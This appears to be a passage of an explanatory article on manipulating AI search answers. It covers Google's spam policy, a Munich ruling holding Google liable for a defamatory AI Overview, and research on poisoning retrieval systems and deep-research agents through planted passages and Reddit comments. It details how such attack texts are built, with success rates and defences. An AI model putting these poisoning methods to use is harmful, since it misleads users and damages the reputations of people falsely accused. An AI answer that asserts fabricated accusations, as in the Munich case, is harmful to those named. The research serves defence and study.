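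Germain's article is a less obvious case. Most of the practices that Google lists involve either a technical trick, such as hidden text or bought links, or a large volume of similar pages, and he used neither. The article does fit the broad definition in the first line, since he meant to manipulate AI answers, and Google reserves the right to act against spam that is not on its list. But to apply that definition, somebody has to know that the text is false and what its author intended. Automated filters can look for hidden text much more easily than they can check whether a championship took place in South Dakota.

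Google's treatment of new pages may help an attacker with access to a respected site, because Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of the site unless it detects that a section differs. When outsiders place material on a site mainly to benefit from its reputation, reviewers can impose a manual action on those pages outside the European Economic Area. For users inside the area, Google may instead rank the section separately from the rest of the site, without a manual penalty. Some sponsored articles of the kind that Germain found as sources for financial answers could therefore be treated more leniently there.

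There is little evidence of how well Google has enforced the policy since May. Its policy page does not show how many sites have been penalised for manipulating AI answers, or how often manipulation still succeeds. Podqi's result for Gemini came out six months after the change, but it concerns the chatbot, whereas the new wording covers AI responses in Google Search. A useful test would submit the same questions to AI Overviews before and after the change, repeat each one many times and check who wrote the cited pages.

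### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Google's spam policy targets people who publish deceptive pages. In a judgment of 28 May 2026, Germany's Regional Court Munich I considered what Google itself owes to someone harmed by an AI Overview (LG München I, 2026, file number 26 O 869/26).

The claimants were two connected publishing companies in Munich. In January 2026, a search for their online shop's name and *Betrugsmasche*, German for a scam, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*. The overview accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions, linked them to unrelated companies, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Its first source was a law firm's warning about someone else, which did not mention the publishers.

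The publishers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still returned a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. The court nevertheless issued an injunction against most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The system could still generate the claims again after the text was corrected.

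*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. An indirect interferer contributes to someone else's infringement. Courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers, so a search engine has to act only when someone notifies it of an obvious infringement on a page in its results. A direct interferer causes the infringement itself, and the Munich court classified Google as one.

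The court distinguished an AI Overview from a list of links. The Overview put the material into its own words and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the advice at the end, and Google alone controls the system that wrote it. Above all, the text contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The owners of those pages had not defamed the publishers, so there was no point in suing them, and the publishers would have had no adequate remedy if Google were not responsible either. The court added that people can use the internet perfectly well without AI Overviews, whereas earlier rulings had protected search engines because nobody could find anything without them.

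Google argued that users know they should not trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally free its author from liability. It relied on older press cases about people who read only the front page of a newspaper, which held that a headline must be defensible by itself if it makes sense without the rest of the story. It also observed that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

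The ruling is a preliminary injunction from a regional court and does not bind other courts. Google has announced an appeal, and Security Management quotes its spokesperson as calling the decision "not yet final". The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google, in a later statement, repeated the argument that people can check for themselves.

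Vetrugno sees German courts converging on this view. A Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for a false AI Overview, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false. The higher regional court in Hamm reached a similar position under competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes at least one exception, a decision by the Regional Court Berlin II on 1 June, four days after the Munich ruling. The Berlin judges rejected trademark and competition claims over AI summaries, reasoning that users understand that these summarise other people's websites. The legal claims were different, but the Berlin and Munich courts disagree about what readers take an AI answer to be.

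### How the ruling applies to a planted claim

The Munich court did not have to consider poisoning, because Google's system had mixed up the companies without outside manipulation. Poisoning would have been at issue if a competitor had published a false investigation accusing the publishers of subscription fraud and the AI Overview had summarised it accurately.

Several parts of the reasoning would still apply. The answer would still be in Google's words and structure, and readers would have no more reason to check it. Liability of this kind does not depend on fault, so Google could not escape an injunction merely by showing that someone had deceived its system. Google also pointed to real complaints about the publishers on review sites and in forums, but the court rejected this defence because such complaints do not prove that what they say is true. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege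 for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* notes that Google bore the burden of proof for factual claims that damaged the publishers' reputation, and a planted article would be no better as proof than the complaints were.

The argument that mattered most to the court would no longer apply, though, because the false claim would now appear in a source. The publishers could in principle sue its author, which weakens the argument that they would otherwise have no remedy, but they might never find out who the author was.

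Poisoning also defeats the check that the court expected of Google. The judges thought Google could compare its answer with its source pages, even without contacting their owners. That comparison would have exposed the mix-up in this case, since the law firm's article never mentioned the publishers, but a faithful summary of a planted article would pass. To find the error, Google would have to investigate whether the article itself was true. The court left open how far such a duty would go and whether any duty to check arises before someone complains.

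A court that followed the Munich ruling could therefore plausibly order Google to stop repeating a planted accusation after the victim had complained, but it would need further reasons. The ruling protects a company's reputation, so readers who lose money by calling a false support number or buying from a cloned shop would have to base a claim on different law.

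## PoisonedRAG: planting passages in a searchable collection

To measure a success rate, which Germain's hoax could not provide, researchers build their own RAG system, plant texts in its collection and record its answer to every question. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) formally defined this kind of attack, and later researchers use their method as the baseline. The paper describes an earlier attack that planted strings of random characters. A system would retrieve these strings for many different questions, but they could not make the model give a particular answer.

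### What the attacker knows and wants

The attacker chooses some target questions and a false target answer for each. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the question is who runs OpenAI and the target answer is Tim Cook. The attacker can add a few texts per question to the collection, but cannot read it or query the LLM. In the black-box setting, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever, the model that turns texts into vectors. In the white-box setting, the attacker has a copy of the retriever, which is realistic when a system uses one that anyone can download, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default.

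Attackers could plant the texts through Wikipedia edits, their own websites or an employee with access to a company's documents. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. In their experiments, however, they put the texts straight into the collection. Texts posted on live websites, for example as Reddit comments, also have to get past moderators, crawlers and ranking systems.

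Let *D* be the clean collection and Γ the set of planted texts. There are *M* target questions, *Q_i* is one of them and *R_i* is its target answer. *E*(*Q_i*, *D* ∪ Γ) stands for the top-k texts for *Q_i* from the clean and planted texts together. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise over Γ: (1/*M*) × Σ 𝟙[LLM(*Q_i*, *E*(*Q_i*, *D* ∪ Γ)) = *R_i*]

The term 𝟙[…] equals 1 when the LLM's answer matches the target answer and 0 when it doesn't, and the sum runs over all *M* target questions. The attacker chooses texts to maximise the share of these questions for which the system gives the target answer. This share is the attack success rate.

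A standard way to solve such a problem is to compute how each small change to the text would affect the answer and improve the text step by step. This requires a great deal of computation and access to the LLM's parameters, which the attacker does not have. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced the problem with two simpler conditions that each planted text should meet.

### The retrieval and generation conditions

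The retrieval condition requires the planted text to be among the top-k results for the target question, since otherwise the LLM never receives it. The generation condition requires the LLM to give the target answer when it receives only the planted text. This is a simplification, because the LLM normally receives other texts too, but Zou and colleagues reason that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

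For a single planted text, the chance of success is roughly a product:

P(success) ≈ P(retrieved) × P(target answer | retrieved)

The two conditions can conflict. In the star projector example, a text that only repeated the shopper's question would get the highest possible similarity score, 1.00, but would not recommend any lamp. A persuasive passage about one lamp might share too little with the question to be in the top-k.

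Both failures showed up in the experiments. On a set of questions called Natural Questions, planted copies of the question filled all the retrieved places but produced the target answer only 3% of the time. Misleading passages with nothing added to help retrieval succeeded 69% of the time, and the system retrieved fewer than half of them. (On another set, HotpotQA, the same kind of passage succeeded every time without help, so the conflict does not always arise.)

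Zou and colleagues resolved the conflict by building each planted text from two parts, one for each condition. They first had GPT-4 write the misleading part, in about 30 words, and checked whether a model that read only this part gave the target answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 tried again, needing fewer than three attempts on average. They then added a second part to get the text retrieved. In the black-box setting, this was the target question itself, which raises the similarity score without contradicting the false claim. In the white-box setting, they used the retriever to adjust the words to maximise the whole text's score.

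### Results on three collections

The researchers tested 100 questions from each of three public collections. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO draws on web pages. HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts. For each question, the researchers used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer and planted five texts. The system retrieved five texts per question (*k* = 5) and instructed the LLM to answer from those texts, or to say so if they did not contain the answer.

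| Collection | Clean texts | Success with PaLM 2 | Range across eight LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 89–96% |

These are black-box results, obtained without knowledge of the retriever. Knowing the retriever made little difference. With PaLM 2, success was again 97% on Natural Questions and fell to 94% on HotpotQA, possibly because the adjusted words garbled the text. Keeping the retriever secret therefore gives an operator almost no protection.

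An automatic check counted an attack as a success if the target answer appeared anywhere in the LLM's output. When the researchers read the answers, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions dropped from 97% to 92%. In one answer that the check had counted, GPT-4 said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber composed it in reality.

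In 1,000 tests with questions that the attacker had not targeted, the system retrieved a planted text 0.3% of the time, and none of the answers changed. So an operator who checks a random sample of answers would probably not notice the attack.

The researchers used only target questions with short factual answers, because they needed something definite to check. They mentioned biased product recommendations as a possible use of the attack but did not measure its success on open questions such as which lamp is best.

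### Why the share of the whole collection misleads

Five planted texts among 2,681,468 clean ones make up about 0.0002% of the collection. But the model received only five texts per question, and on Natural Questions 96% of these were planted, or 4.8 out of five on average. The 97% is therefore less surprising than the planted texts' share of the collection suggests, because the model usually had no other source to go by.

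The size of the collection hardly mattered, as in the projector example. Zou and colleagues repeated the test on a copy of English Wikipedia divided into 21,015,324 texts, nearly eight times as many as before, and the success rate on the Natural Questions targets was still 95%.

They also varied the number of planted texts among the five that the model received:

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
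|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The planted share of the top-k matters a great deal, but an attacker doesn't need a majority. A single planted text succeeded about half the time against four clean ones. One reason may be that many clean texts are on the right subject but don't answer the question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the top five texts for 50 Natural Questions queries in an unattacked system. For most queries, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. A lone planted text may therefore compete with only one or two texts that support the correct answer.

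Retrieving more texts dilutes the planted ones. With five planted texts, success stayed high up to *k* = 5 and fell as *k* rose further. At *k* = 50 the planted texts made up about a tenth of what the model received, yet the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. An attacker can also respond by planting more texts, while the operator pays for the extra reading on every question, including all those that nobody has attacked. (Defences that answer from each source separately can offer guarantees, but these also depend on how many of the top-k texts are planted.)

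### Why paraphrasing and perplexity filters failed

In the black-box setting, the planted texts contain the exact target question, so a defender might paraphrase each user's question before retrieval to break the match. Zou and colleagues tested this with five GPT-4 paraphrases of each target question. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The defence is weak because a good paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, so its vector stays close to that of the planted text. On HotpotQA, the system still retrieved every planted text.

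The researchers also tried to detect the texts by their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* words it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*w_i* | earlier words))

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each word *w_i* given the words before it. Garbled text has high perplexity, so a filter can reject everything above a threshold. But GPT-4 wrote the misleading part of each planted text in fluent English, and the added question was normal English too. The planted texts therefore had perplexity similar to that of clean ones, and any threshold low enough to catch most of them would also have rejected a large share of the clean collection. White-box texts were slightly easier to detect because the adjusted words read less naturally.

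Zou and colleagues say only that they based these scores on OpenAI's cl100k_base. This is a tokenizer, which splits text into units and cannot calculate probabilities, so it is unclear which language model they used. Their explanation is still plausible, because perplexity measures fluency and a false sentence can be fluent.

A third filter, which removed duplicate texts, had no effect because it deleted only exact copies and GPT-4 had worded each misleading part differently. A filter for near-duplicates might have done better in the black-box setting, where all five texts for a question contained the same sentence, but the researchers did not test one.

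Some RAG systems assess retrieved texts before using them, and this reduced the attack's success rate more than these filters did. The rate on Natural Questions was 77% with Self-RAG, whose LLM is trained to criticise its own use of sources, and 78% with CRAG, which grades each retrieved text for quality. Both systems check mainly whether texts are relevant, which the planted texts were.

### Discrediting the other sources

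Zhang and colleagues objected that planting five texts per question is laborious and easy to notice. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one. Like PoisonedRAG's black-box version, it includes the target question in the text to get it retrieved. Unlike PoisonedRAG, it then mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as outdated and presents the target answer as the newer finding. This gives the model a reason to discount all the clean texts at once, whereas PoisonedRAG's texts only compete with them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's effect to a tendency of LLMs to trust recent information.

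They tested a version with fixed wording and another that an LLM had rewritten into more natural prose. With GPT-4o mini as the answering model and one planted text per question, success rates were:

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 97% | 98% | 92% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 95% | 97% | 96% |

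An LLM judged whether each answer contained the target answer. For the same PoisonedRAG answers on MS-MARCO, a search for the exact words found the target answer in 58%, the LLM judge in 69% and human readers in 73%. A ten-point difference between two papers may therefore come from the scoring alone.

The clearest evidence that discrediting works comes from a test in which researchers added five texts supporting the correct answer to each question and raised *k* to 10. PoisonedRAG's success rate with one text fell from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions and from 83% to 1% on HotpotQA. The fixed-wording version of CorruptRAG fell much less, to 80% and 74%. Extra sources help a model that favours the answer most sources support, but they help much less if one text leads it to treat all the others as out of date. Operators could not use this defence widely, because they would need to know in advance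 which questions are under attack and what the right answers are.

Paraphrasing the question lowered the success rate of the fixed-wording version from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions and from 92% to 74% on MS-MARCO. Zhang and colleagues also had an LLM check the retrieved texts for explicit instructions. On Natural Questions, it caught 95% of texts that used prompt injection but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, which contain claims but no instructions.

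CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues consider this easy because the attacker can ask the system the question beforehand, although they also assume that the attacker cannot query the system's LLM directly. For most factual questions, a web search would also provide the answer.

### Competing with what the model already knows

A model may also resist a planted text because it learned the right answer in training. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, designed an attack called AuthChain to overcome both this knowledge and the contrary sources with a single document. They build the document in stages:

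- An LLM works out what the question asks for, which people and things it names, and how these are connected.
- It writes a passage that gives the false answer. Another LLM checks whether the passage covers every one of those connections, and a third fills any gaps. The result is an evidence chain, a passage that seems to answer the whole question without help from other documents.
- A further LLM adds signs of authority, such as a supposed endorsement by a suitable institution and a recent date.

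The evidence chain is meant to help with retrieval and outdo clean texts that each cover only part of a complex question. The signs of authority are meant to counter the model's own knowledge. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the success rate was 64% for the evidence chain alone, 48% for the authority passage alone and 81% for both. The authority passage did worse partly because the system retrieved it for only 65% of the questions.

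Across six models, AuthChain's average success rate was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one text, averaged about 60%, 45% and 56%. AuthChain's documents also had lower average perplexity (33.4 against 69.9), so a fluency filter would be even less likely to catch them.

Chang and colleagues tested the effect of authority on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without retrieval. They replaced the right answer in genuine documents with a wrong one, then made a second version that added made-up endorsements to signal authority. When GPT-4o received equal numbers of correct and altered documents, the plain version misled it 17.9% of the time and the endorsed version 55.5%. With three correct documents for every altered one, the rates were 2.5% and 46.1%. So GPT-4o usually rejected a plain false claim about something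 it could probably answer correctly on its own, but often repeated the claim when it came with an endorsement. The Medium article in Ahrefs' test, which posed as an investigation, may have worked in a similar way.

Two defences reduced AuthChain's success considerably, although Chang and colleagues emphasise that it still beat the older attacks. InstructRAG has the model explain how the retrieved documents support an answer, and AstuteRAG compares them with what the model learned in training. Average success on HotpotQA fell from 87% to 46% with InstructRAG and 41% with AstuteRAG. On Natural Questions it fell from 78% to 41% and 29% respectively. AstuteRAG's results suggest that knowledge from training helps against poisoning, but it can't help with later events or a company's internal documents, which are common reasons for using RAG.

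The attack was also weaker when three rounds of related dialogue came before the target question. Its success rate against GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA dropped from 90% to 61%, perhaps because the earlier exchanges contained support for the right answer. Paraphrasing the question changed the results by only a few points. The tests covered only factual questions and public collections, so they don't show how well AuthChain would work against a private collection whose owner verifies each document.

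### Persuasion at the expense of retrieval

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combined these ideas. A ToxicRAG document states that the correct answer used to be accepted, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and claims that several authorities now agree on the target answer. CorruptRAG only labels the old answer as outdated, without giving a reason for the change. Once a ToxicRAG document is drafted, an LLM answers the question using only that document, and if it doesn't give the target answer, the attacker's LLM revises the text.

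Lu and colleagues compared their attack with the earlier ones, allowing each a single document per question. ToxicRAG had the highest success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of collection and model and tied in the other. Its rates ranged from 61% to 91%. The results for Llama 3 8B on MS-MARCO are the most informative, because there the system often failed to retrieve any planted document:

| Attack | Questions with a planted document in the top five | Success | Success divided by retrieval |
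|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 37% | 0.42 |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 83% | 28% | 0.34 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 83% | 58% | 0.70 |
| AuthChain | 77% | 53% | 0.69 |
| ToxicRAG | 66% | 62% | 0.94 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, estimates how often a retrieved document produced the target answer. It is approximate because Lu and colleagues counted retrieval of any planted document as a hit, even if it was written for a different question. Even so, the results again show the conflict between the two conditions. ToxicRAG's documents were the hardest to retrieve but nearly always worked once retrieved, while PoisonedRAG's were the easiest to retrieve but worked less than half the time.

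The success rates are less reliable than those of the earlier studies. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues added 100 planted documents to only 115 to 127 clean passages, so nearly half the collection was false. The HotpotQA collection had 200 clean passages and the MS-MARCO collection 9,139. In a separate test with up to 100,000 clean HotpotQA documents, ToxicRAG's success rate varied less than that of CorruptRAG's fixed-wording version, but this was again a single run. All four answering models were small, and the researchers tested no defences.

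The results also vary more than the comparison suggests. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, ToxicRAG succeeded 88% of the time in the main test, five points more than AuthChain. In another run that the researchers describe as having the same model, retriever and *k*, it succeeded 71% of the time. The fixed-wording version of CorruptRAG reached only 47% to 58% on Natural Questions in this comparison, compared with 89% to 97% in Zhang and colleagues' own tests with larger models. Each attack was run once, possibly on different questions from the others, so a lead of a few points does not show which attack is strongest.

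## Reddit comments and deep-research agents

PoisonedRAG and its successors insert passages directly into a closed collection. A deep-research agent is harder for an attacker to reach because it takes its material from the live web. It is an AI search engine that runs many searches for one question and writes a long report with citations. An LLM splits the question into smaller ones, writes search queries for them, and then writes more queries to fill gaps in the results. A final step turns the accumulated notes into a report. OpenAI and Google each offer an agent of this kind, called Deep Research.

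In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, first released in May 2026, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov at Cornell Tech found that different searches on a topic often led back to the same few pages, and that members of the public could write on many of them. A single comment could therefore affect a report based on dozens of searches, which users might not expect. This could happen even though an attacker can't predict the queries, since the LLM words them differently each time.

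### How often the same page comes back

The researchers call the share of related questions for which a system retrieves a page the page's recurrence. For a page *u*, a system *A* and a set of related questions *Q*, it is

ρ_A(*u*; *Q*) = (1/|*Q*|) × Σ 𝟙[*u* ∈ *R_A*(*q*)]

Here *R_A*(*q*) is the set of pages the system retrieves across all its searches for question *q*. The sum counts the questions for which this set includes *u*.

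Suppose five shoppers ask about star lamp projectors in different words, and an agent retrieves four pages for each. One forum thread turns up for four of the shoppers, a magazine test for two, and 14 other pages for one each. Although the agent has used 16 different pages, the thread's recurrence is 4/5 = 0.8, so a single comment in it could reach four of the five shoppers.

Running more searches can help the attacker. If each search independently has a 10% chance of returning the thread, nine searches have a 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61% chance of returning it at least once. Searches on one subject aren't fully independent, so this is only a rough estimate. The extra searches also return more legitimate pages, which may outweigh the planted text.

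Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included cancelling a subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding brunch in Detroit. All three agents searched Google and used GPT-4o mini, a fairly old and small model, to write. STORM researches a question from three perspectives, with three rounds for each. Co-STORM passes the question between several LLM roles that add to shared notes, and OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics.

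User-generated content made up 16.7% of the URLs that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. The researchers counted content from eight platforms, and Reddit supplied more than half of the user-generated URLs in every system. STORM had 163 recurring pages, meaning pages it retrieved for at least two questions on the same topic, while Co-STORM had 54 and OmniThink had 40. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions about whether a Roomba or a Dyson vacuum cleaner was better.

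Those 11 questions, however, were one original question and ten rewordings of it by an LLM. The researchers built the other topics the same way, from one to three original questions. Similar questions lead to similar pages, so the study probably overstates how often pages recur across everything people ask about a subject. The researchers also chose topics on which they expected to find user-generated content. Even among these topics, recurrence varied widely. STORM found 48 recurring pages about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service but only one about weight-loss supplements, a topic on which the other two agents found none.

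### Exposure, citation and mention

To test an attack without posting anything online, the researchers built GEOSTORM, a program that sits between an agent and its search results. GEOSTORM adds the planted text to the end of what the search returned, but only when the agent retrieves a chosen page.

Reddit blocks the simple page requests that these agents make, so for a Reddit thread they normally receive only the search snippet, about 25 words long. In the main test, the researchers added about 13 words promoting something fictitious, such as a restaurant or a dating app. For each agent and topic, they altered the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs. They then recorded three outcomes:

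- exposure, when the agent received the altered text
- citation, when the report cited the altered page
- mention, when the report named the fictitious product or business

Citing the altered Reddit thread doesn't by itself show that the attack worked, because the thread still contains genuine comments that the report may be citing. A report that mentions the invented business may also cite the wrong source for it. One OmniThink report recommended an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin and cited the websites of two real restaurants. The report included the altered thread in its list of sources, but didn't cite it for that recommendation.

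No report mentioned a fictitious name without exposure, so

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention given exposure)

For Co-STORM this is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or 30.7%. With one altered page per topic, the results were:

| Agent | Exposure | Citation | Mention given exposure | Mention in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
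| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

When agents were exposed to the planted content, 38–51% of their reports mentioned the fictitious name. The paper's introduction describes these figures correctly, but its abstract describes them as the share of reports that cited the planted content, without limiting them to cases of exposure. An attacker who altered one page would have got the name into 22–37% of all reports.

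Even "all runs" may not cover all 176 questions. No whole number out of 176 gives 60.6% or 76.2%, so the rates can't come from one run of each question, and the paper doesn't explain which runs it counted. The paper also lists no exposed OmniThink question for the vacuum cleaners, although the agent had earlier found the same video every time, so a page that recurs in one set of runs may be missing from the next.

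### What the test takes for granted

On the live web, a comment has to pass moderation and be indexed, and a search engine then has to select it from everything else on the page. GEOSTORM skips these steps by adding the comment's text directly to the snippet, where it makes up about a third of the words. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how long such comments survive or how search results change over time.

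The success rate on the live web would be closer to

Pr(comment survives and is indexed) × Pr(agent retrieves the page) × Pr(agent receives the comment) × Pr(mention given exposure)

The main test in effect sets the first and third terms to 1. If half of all planted comments survived and one in five of those reached the snippet, STORM's 37.1% would fall to 3.7%. Nobody has measured either rate, so this example only shows how much the result depends on them.

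The evidence that an attacker needn't know the user's wording is also limited. The LLM that wrote the planted passages had most or all of a topic's questions in its prompt, so the tests don't show how well a passage works for questions the attacker hadn't thought of.

The study best measures the last term, mention given exposure, which depended partly on how each agent handled its sources. Co-STORM copied every retrieved snippet into its notes, and its reports cited the altered page whenever the agent had received it. OmniThink passed on only the three pieces of text most similar to each section of the report, which kept some planted text out.

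Co-STORM was also more likely to mention the fictitious service when the planted text was longer. In a separate test on cancelling Xfinity, it did so in 15% of exposed runs with eight planted words, 72% with 13 and 100% with 21. It cited the page every time at all three lengths.

Some claims were also easier to plant than others. STORM mentioned a fictitious roadside assistance company in every exposed run but never mentioned an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that LLMs are more cautious about unknown currencies. Co-STORM mentioned the fictitious vacuum cleaner in 14% of exposed runs and STORM in 18%, perhaps because a question that compares two named products gives little reason to mention a third. Most topics had only 11 questions, so these rates are imprecise.

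### Whole threads instead of snippets

Some commercial systems may be able to read whole Reddit threads. To imitate them, the researchers fetched complete threads from an archive, so the test did not depend on whether a search engine would choose the added comment for its snippet. They altered three pages per topic, adding about 130 words to the end of each, where an agent that shortens long texts is most likely to cut them.

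| Agent | Snippets: mention given exposure | Whole threads: mention given exposure | Whole threads: mention in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61.9% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 52.4% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 41.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

The snippet column also comes from tests with three altered pages, but the paper compares whole threads with the test that altered one snippet, which makes the loss look smaller. With three altered pages in both tests, giving the agents whole threads instead of snippets lowered the mention rate by 9 to 12 percentage points, even though the planted text was ten times as long.

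Still, the attack worked surprisingly often for text that made up only 0.5–3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. None of the three agents checks the parts of a page separately, so a comment at the bottom of a useful thread is accepted with the rest. The abstract describes these results as citation rates from poisoning an entire subreddit (one of Reddit's topic-based communities), but the results table shows that they are mention rates given exposure, from three altered pages.

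### A compound that does not exist

The researchers later ran a test with 460 questions adapted from posts on subreddits about supplements and experimental drugs. They kept only questions about whether to take a substance with little good evidence behind it, whether it was safe, or what others had experienced with it. The planted text promoted a fictitious compound, and Co-STORM wrote the reports from search snippets.

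Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports (10%). It received the text about a third as often as in the main test, as expected with questions that real people had asked about many different substances. But when it did receive the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main test.

In one example, the planted text posed as a user who had switched to the fictitious compound and felt better. The original report included a figure from a medical website, where 19% of reviewers had found the real drug less effective. The report produced after the attack kept this figure but added that some of these reviewers had switched to the compound, which turned one invented user into several and mixed them with real survey data. The planted text also named the drug that the person requesting the report had asked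 about, and a single comment could hardly name every drug in the test.

### OpenAI's and Google's products

The researchers asked OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research the same 176 questions and looked only at the citations. They didn't attack either product because both run retrieval on their companies' servers, where GEOSTORM can't intervene, and because they considered it unethical to publish false text on the live web.

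User-generated content accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) but 3 of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). The earlier study of questions about political parties found a similar contrast between the two companies' models. Gemini cited one YouTube video, about cancelling Xfinity, 19 times. Its agent may therefore be open to the same attack, but we can't tell from citation counts how often the attack would succeed. OpenAI's agent isn't necessarily safe either, because an agent can use a page without citing it.

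404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* presented the findings as applying to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search, but the experiments measured success only on the three open-source agents.

Exposure can also change within days. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported data from Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI answers for marketers. Reddit's average share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from 3.83% in late July and early August to 0.52% in mid-August. Over the same period, Reddit citations fell by 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode. Promptwatch suspected that OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT selects sources but couldn't rule out a fault in its own data collection. If the fall was real, that change did more to keep planted Reddit comments out of ChatGPT's citations than moderators could easily have done.

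### Three defences and their costs

**Blocking the platforms.** The researchers had Co-STORM ignore all eight platforms, which stops any attack that relies on them. The agent didn't search for replacements, so the average number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the number of citations from 14.9 to 12.9. The reports' average grade from an LLM, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26.

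According to the abstract, blocking degrades the reports, but a loss of 0.04 points is weak evidence of this. Zhang and colleagues argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and miss the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since someone cancelling a subscription may learn more from other customers than from the company's help page. But it would mean that the main harm from blocking is still unmeasured. A fixed list also leaves gaps. Several reports in the study cited Xfinity's customer forum, which is open to public posts but wasn't among the eight platforms on the list.

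An agent could use an LLM to screen each retrieved text before relying on it. Screening only user-generated content would require 7–11% more LLM calls, and screening everything would require 33–61% more. The researchers calculated these increases but didn't report how many planted texts the screening would catch.

They did test three fluency-based detectors that need less computation, using 300 snippets with planted text and 300 without. The best scored 0.675, meaning it had a 67.5% chance of ranking a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. Planted snippets were on average more fluent than genuine ones, so the usual perplexity filter, which removes awkward text, would throw out real people's comments and keep the advertising. Removing fluent text instead would work only slightly better than guessing, and it would penalise people who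 write well.

**Checking the finished report.** The researchers compared each successfully attacked report with the unattacked report on the same question. The two were more alike than unattacked reports on different questions about the same topic. A filter for unusual reports would therefore have to reject many unattacked ones before it caught the attacked ones. Two unattacked runs of the same question would have been a fairer baseline, because some of the difference between reports on a topic comes from the questions themselves. An operator also has no report known to be clean. Running every question twice would double the cost without providing one, since both runs might retrieve the planted comment.

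### Moderators as the main filter

Triedman told 404 Media that these systems in effect rely on Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors to decide what to trust. His co-author Zhang said that LLMs treat a random comment and a government website almost alike. Their study didn't test that comparison, and Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much more likely to repeat a falsehood when it came with a claimed endorsement by an institution. Zhang's claim and this finding could both be true if models respond to signs of authority in the text but are little affected by who published it.

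In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, stopped accepting separate posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, compounds that people often inject and many of which haven't been properly tested in humans. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators blamed companies using the subreddit to influence AI answers, along with a surge of interest in peptides. The Cornell Tech paper suggests that publicity about its findings led a supplements subreddit to change its moderation, but it cites this article, which appeared a week before 404 Media covered the study.

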